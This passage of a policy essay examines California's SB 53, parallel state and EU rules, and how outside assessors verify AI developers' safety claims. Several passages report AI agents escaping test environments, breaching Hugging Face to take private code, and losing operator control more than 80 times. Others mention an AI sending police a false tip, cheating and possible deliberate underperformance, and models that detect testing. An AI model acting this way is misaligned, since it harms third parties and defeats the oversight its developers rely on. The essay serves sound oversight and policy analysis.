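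If a court found violations, the maximum fine would depend on how it counted them. The maximum would be $3 million if the court counted one violation per release, and $9 million if it counted one for each release in each of the three categories with tiers. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $9 million in less than eight hours.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

If a developer promises to publish a risk tier in every category for every model, then omits one category from five releases, it could owe up to $5 million. A developer that promises only to assess risks "as appropriate" and publishes nothing about that category has not clearly broken the law, even though the public learns just as little from it.

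SB 53 makes vague promises safer than precise ones. Companies already made vague promises, and Stelling and colleagues found them in most frameworks in 2025, but the law gives companies' lawyers a new reason to insist on them. For example, OpenAI's framework says of outside experts that "we may solicit and obtain input" from them. That statement arguably satisfies the requirement to describe how the company uses third parties, and it would be almost impossible to break.

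The Attorney General could raise two objections, though both would need a sympathetic judge. The act requires a framework to describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds, so a framework without any thresholds might not comply. The ban on misleading statements could also apply to a company that implied a firm commitment and later relied on an escape clause.

Legislators could solve more of the problem by requiring a minimum content:

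- For each catastrophic risk named in the act, the framework states at least one threshold and the evidence that would show a model had crossed it.
- It states what the company will do then, and who decides.
- For every new model, the company reports whether the model reached each threshold, did not reach it, or has not had an assessment, with a reason in the last case.
- The report identifies the version of the framework in force on the day of release.

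The third rule would have settled the dispute over Astra, because OpenAI would have had to report a result for loss of control or admit that it had none. None of the four rules would require a particular test, since a test might be out of date within a year. The state could also adopt a rule from contract law, where courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have gained nothing in February by calling its own wording ambiguous.

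A company could still set its thresholds so high that no model would reach them. Requiring minimum content makes a lax framework visible, but the state would need a different kind of law to forbid one. More precise requirements could also be harder to defend in court if xAI wins its free-speech challenge to California's training-data law.

### Enforcement so far

California's most important action against a frontier developer rests at least partly on older laws. The state opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of that month, it served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into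 incidents involving the company's models. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), a statement announcing the suit, he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court.

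Suing under older laws makes sense because SB 53 provides only for fines, while this suit asks for an injunction, which could change how OpenAI tests its models. The state had also considered the Hugging Face breach to be below SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents. Under the older laws, a company's published safety claims can still become evidence that it misled people. That may encourage companies to be accurate, but it also gives them another reason to promise less.

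In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. The two counts may be based on different definitions, and many of the 80 may have been trivial, but the gap suggests that the public has seen only a minority of the cases.

Even California says it has had trouble getting details. It says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the accusation that the company withheld "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. If this account is right, subpoenas were not enough to get the documents quickly. SB 53 doesn't give the state a routine right to inspect models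 or records, so its investigators have to rely on subpoenas and the courts.

The federal government may become involved too. Duball noted reports in late September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, as California's SB 53 does. It is stricter in some respects, with a deadline of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident, rather than California's 15 days, and fines of up to $3 million for each repeat violation. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. This office may be more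 useful than the higher fines, because its staff will be responsible for reading developers' documents before anything goes wrong.

Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, treats the three states' laws as one approach based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ enough that a developer will need to check each one, but a framework written for one state should cover much of what the others require.

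### What Europe asks for

The EU's AI Act covers more models than SB 53. It applies to general-purpose models of all kinds, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The EU presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act has no revenue test. The table leaves out the summary of training content that the Act requires.

| Who receives it | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
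|---|---|---|
| The public | The safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where they help to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Regulators only | Summaries of internal-use risk, and incident reports | The full framework, a detailed report on each model with systemic risk, technical documentation on request, and reports of serious incidents |
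| Business customers | Nothing specific | Documentation on the model's abilities and limits for companies that build on it |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

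OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is its complete framework for California and the public summary of a separate framework for the EU, so European regulators can see more than Californians can. OpenAI will decide at least every six months whether to update its European report on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable one is due in less than a month. OpenAI released flagship models in September and November 2026, so it could rely on the last exception fairly often.

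EU law entitles a firm that builds software on another company's AI model to documentation of what the model can and can't do. SB 53 includes no equivalent duty to customers. A firm building a letter-drafting program, for example, can use the documentation to choose suitable tests before selling the program to a hospital. Patients don't receive the documentation, but they may benefit from the tests.

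Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and evaluate models itself, and the Commission has been able to require developers to restrict or withdraw them. The EU's 2026 amendments mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Most of those rules are now due in December 2027. The amendments kept the main disclosure duties for general-purpose models. The delay affects organisations that deploy AI more than those that develop it, so information about AI in use will improve later than information about the models.

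### Is a duty to disclose enough?

Supporters of SB 53 argue that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may fix bad rules in place, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report proposes trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in SB 53, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services. The American Enterprise Institute also regards compulsory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

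California's law so far relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. The state receives summaries, but the legislature dropped the audits. Ziosi and colleagues call the act a first step and accept that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents. The act can still be valuable, since the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a legal commitment only because the law had made the company publish one.

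Critics who want stricter laws argue that disclosure is too weak if nobody can act on it. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Under SB 53, a developer could honestly report that its model was very dangerous and release it anyway, unless its own framework forbade that. OpenAI promises in its framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The act makes this promise binding, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. A fine of $1 million is also unlikely to change a company's decision if waiting another month would cost it $100 million in sales.

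A state with the power to block releases would need a standard for using it, and no agreed standard exists. The Institute for Security and Technology noted in its review of a proposed federal framework that even cyber and weapons-related abilities lack agreed methods of evaluation. An official deciding whether Astra was too dangerous would depend heavily on OpenAI's own tests. The state could instead have a narrower power to delay a release when a company has skipped an assessment that its framework requires, or has refused to show the regulator the result. An official would only have to establish whether the assessment exists, which is much easier than judging how dangerous the model is. Such a delay would cost a large developer far more than the current fine.

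### Widening the law, or replacing it

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach, it asked California to strengthen the law. The proposed changes would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to better protect the whole development process against models that get around security controls. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) described OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law.

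OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covers only conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would qualify because the agents downloaded private code. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would not qualify, because Claude didn't bypass any security controls or obtain confidential information.

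The proposal might also help OpenAI against its competitors. The company said its own new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, a technology executive quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), warned that other companies might not be able to absorb such costs. Applying the existing revenue threshold to the monitoring requirement would address much of this concern, because a start-up would face no new expense until its revenue exceeded $500 million, when it could probably afford it.

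Companies also object to a different law in each state. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its blueprint for a federal law, calls for "harmonized legal frameworks" in place of isolated rules. The objection has some merit, because a single incident could start different deadlines in New York and California, with different definitions of what the company must report. But OpenAI and Anthropic have each managed to cover California and the EU with one published framework, so the burden of overlapping disclosure rules looks modest for companies of their size. Conflicting rules about what a model may do would be a much bigger problem.

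Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while the country lacked a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The act gives way to federal law wherever Congress overrides it. In the autumn of 2026, companies were starting to adopt a safety framework from President Donald Trump that relies on them to police themselves.

The order in which Congress acts could matter as much as the content of a federal law. Congress can cancel state laws with a single sentence, but setting up an agency, hiring its staff and agreeing on tests takes years. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that if Congress cancelled the state rules first, they would be gone before the federal ones worked. During that time, a company that published no framework might not be breaking any law. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty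 in force until a federal agency was ready to enforce its replacement.

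## How outsiders can check what companies say

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but someone first has to discover that the statement is misleading. The law doesn't provide for audits, so most of the checking falls to assessors invited by the companies, government institutes, employees, and researchers using public information. How much they can verify depends mainly on the information they can access.

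### One claim at four levels of access

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses it when its models' abilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than more computing power. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

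Someone who has only the published report can check whether its evidence supports the claim. This often exposes a weak argument, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report that called the risk of catastrophe from automated research very low. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which readers of the published summary had little chance of noticing.

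Anyone with ordinary access to the models can run the same tests on each new release and see whether scores are rising faster. This misses models that the company uses only internally, and faster progress could come from more computing power. For other thresholds too, ordinary access makes it easier to disprove a company's claim than to confirm it. If a developer says its model can't break into a company network, one successful break-in refutes the claim, but 100 failures may show only that the public version's filter works.

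Deeper access solves that problem by letting assessors test a version without the filter, read the model's raw reasoning and attack the safeguards directly. In its 2025 test of GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also revealed many cases of cheating. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and in October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

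But even complete access to a model can't settle Anthropic's claim about the speed of its research, which is a fact about the company and not the model, so METR needed records and interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

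METR's assessors also read the private version of the Risk Report, in which Anthropic expressed less certainty than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

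The public statement was defensible, but it left out the most useful fact, that Anthropic was very close to the threshold. The estimate of 1.97 can't support a firm "not yet" against a threshold of 2, because the uncertainty is far larger than the 0.03 difference. METR's own analysis of benchmark scores suggested that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Nobody outside the company could have learned from the August report that the threshold might already have been reached.

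### What makes an assessor credible

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for expertise and independence, and rules out assessors who own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These requirements are sensible, but an assessor who meets them can still produce a misleading report if the company chooses the question. OpenAI had monitors that read its agents' reasoning, but didn't run them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI had asked an assessor only how well the monitors worked, the assessor could have given an accurate, favourable answer a week before the breach.

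The timing of access matters as well as the amount. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo sells services in this field and would benefit from more access, but OpenAI's account of the breach supports Apollo's argument.

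Few people know how to test a frontier model, and they are often not independent, because they have usually worked at a frontier developer or alongside its staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says outsiders need tests they can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests partly address the problem of social ties, because a second team can run them.

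An assessor also has to protect the confidential information it receives. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they did not reach anything sensitive, but a developer could reasonably ask about such incidents before handing over its records.

There is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR took no money from Anthropic for its November report, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August, more than most other assessors could raise. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps other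 organisations adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the models. Developers could instead pay into a common fund from which a public body would hire assessors, who could then write harsh reports without losing their next contract.

### The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to information that an outside tester wouldn't get. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give such assessors access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

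The table compares the METR arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose assessors published the most detailed terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
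| Access | Company laptops, an office, and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Veto over publication | None | None announced | None, but no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
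| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce can say if they affected its conclusions |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, while its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic can still remove information such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026).

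OpenAI's assessors have narrower jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked like contract work, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down.

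Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts computing power, equipment and workspace, but no other payment. The most serious restriction is that it cannot publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI traced most of the Hugging Face activity to a research model it never meant to release, so Transluce could have found the problem in that model and been unable to tell the public. The full findings will still go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

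Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what an employee said in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week during training. Apollo could publish this if the logs showed it. If there were no logs and OpenAI declined to confirm the remark, Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined. That right is valuable because it lets readers draw conclusions from the refusal.

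In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the program's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. There are indeed no such standards, but OpenAI didn't need them to keep Altman's promise, since Anthropic had already shown one way to do it.

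OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before they became public. A delay makes sense for an unrepaired security flaw, but not for a finding that OpenAI skipped a test, since publishing that wouldn't help attackers.

### What the first findings looked like after redaction

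The OpenAI assessments had barely begun by early December, so most of the evidence on how embedded assessment works comes from METR's November report on Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's benchmark analysis gave an estimate of 1.9 times, which fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

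METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

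Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, whereas the terms it announced in October limit redactions to narrow categories. METR had started the work in August, which may explain the difference. The October terms are still largely untested, and their effect will depend heavily on whether Anthropic treats figures on computing power or staff productivity as protected.

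The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic has a fair reason to keep its research data from competitors. A committee of politicians may also be a poor place to keep such data, since its members change and few have the expertise to interpret it. But these are not reasons to withhold the evidence from every public body. Anthropic could show it to technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, who could tell the committee whether it supports METR's conclusions.

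### Governments as testers

Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models from the leading companies. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament that the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend. A government tester can compare several companies' models on the same tasks, whereas a company can't test its rivals' unreleased models. A government tester can also use classified knowledge of weapons that a private assessor would never receive.

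The UK's AI Security Institute relies on companies to invite it to examine their models. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, says Britain's rules lack statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims, requirements for evidence before release and a power to stop a dangerous system. Without legal access, the institute has to consider whether a harsh public report would lead a company to withhold its next model. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. The EU's AI Office has had the legal power to evaluate models since August, so it doesn't face the problem of access in the same form.

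In December Microsoft called for mandatory testing before release. A law requiring this might favour large developers, as OpenAI's proposals for SB 53 might. But today, a company that waits for test results may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the law would reduce that risk by making every company at the frontier wait.

The length of testing would be the hardest part of such a law to get right. METR's assessment at Anthropic took over eleven weeks, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after ten. Testing every flagship model that thoroughly would therefore delay each release until its successor was almost ready. A government could instead examine the company's procedures continuously and run a shorter test on each model, with a longer one if the model's abilities had changed sharply. The shorter test would find fewer problems, particularly if the model could detect that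 it was being tested.

Governments also make mistakes with AI agents. Narayan's statement listed the AI Security Institute among the organisations that had reported incidents over the summer in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. The institute was right to report the incident, and it can still be a suitable tester, but a state tester needs secure facilities and someone outside it to review how it uses them. Secrecy is another weakness, because if officials tell a company privately that its model failed, the public learns nothing unless the law requires officials to publish at least the outcome.

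### What employees can report

Employees often know about a skipped test long before any assessor does. SB 53 protects some of them. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to each person who makes one.

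Critics complained that late amendments had narrowed these protections. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the computing cluster and notices that nobody switched on the monitors may fall outside that definition. California's general whistleblower law covers more workers, but it deals with violations of the law, and a dangerous decision may be legal.

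SB 53 also doesn't list outside assessors or journalists among the people an employee can safely tell. That omission became important on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communication with METR, an outside assessor, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

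The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an assessor something true and important. A company is entitled to stop staff from sharing customer data or security details, even with METR. But the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, OpenAI's embedded assessors will hear less from its staff, whatever the written terms allow.

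Legislators could help both sides with a clear rule that adds approved assessors to the list of people to whom employees may report safety concerns, and requires those assessors to protect confidential material. OpenAI could still discipline an employee who leaked a trade secret to a competitor, but not one who told METR that a monitor was off.

Former employees can speak more freely, though their knowledge soon goes out of date. On 13 October the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, then immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). This format is better than a newspaper interview because the companies have to answer in public while the details are fresh.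 The committee later named whistleblower protection as another gap in British rules.

### Researchers who have no agreement with the company

Independent researchers can choose their own questions and publish without anyone's approval. Their main obstacle is that a good safety test often looks like an attack. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid bypassing safeguards, so a researcher who tries to get weapons advice from a chatbot can lose their account and perhaps face a lawsuit.

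*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for outside researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for such research, or gives them an independent appeal if it does. Researchers need both, because they can't do the work without an account even if they are safe from lawsuits. Companies would find it difficult to tell researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers, but registering studies in advance with a university or another trusted body would deal with most cases.

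Even without these protections, outsiders found the failures in commercial face recognition, the intrusion at Hugging Face and the missing risk tiers in OpenAI's system cards. Outsiders can check more when a model's weights are open, because researchers can undo the training that makes the model refuse requests and see what it can do.

Outsiders can also build on what assessors publish. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. She compared the public version with the wording of Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold for acceleration. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Her argument could be wrong, but anyone can follow it, unlike the redacted evidence.

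### Can an audit make a weak practice look sound?

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. On this view, embedding METR in the company is worse than doing nothing, because it looks like oversight. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank can't make them leave.

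How much a reader should trust a passed audit depends on how often the auditor fails unsound claims. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a company's safety claim is sound. If the auditor passes 95% of sound claims and 80% of unsound ones, a pass should raise the reader's confidence only to 64%. If the auditor passes just 20% of unsound claims, a pass should raise it to 88%. A company with an unsound claim would prefer the first audit, and a reader who sees only the words "independently assessed" can't tell which one the company used.

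METR's record at Anthropic suggests that it is closer to the second kind. It called the evidence in the February report inadequate, published the miscounted survey answer, and in November contradicted the impression Anthropic had given in August, none of which it would have done if it existed to flatter Anthropic. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the February report in response, so criticism can have some effect even without a penalty. But Gyges is right about authority. METR agreed each time that the overall risk was low, so nobody knows what would happen if it concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

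Even with full access, two groups of reviewers could disagree about what counts as crossing a threshold, because the AI industry has no equivalent of accounting rules. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which will at least let readers compare one assessment with another. A full standard would also define the claim being tested, the minimum evidence needed to support it, and how to report the conclusion, including when reviewers could not establish the claim.

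A lighter combination of measures is enough for some claims. If a developer states that its released model refuses dangerous requests, a safe harbour for researchers and the existing law on misleading statements would expose most false claims with little effort. To check claims about internal models and research, assessors need access to records and to staff whom the company hasn't selected, and someone other than the company should appoint the assessors. The unredacted report should go to a public body with technical staff and the power to delay a release, or to restrict internal use, if the company refuses access or can't support its claim. Under such a system, Anthropic could still have hidden its research data from competitors, but a public body would have had the full report without relying on Anthropic's goodwill.
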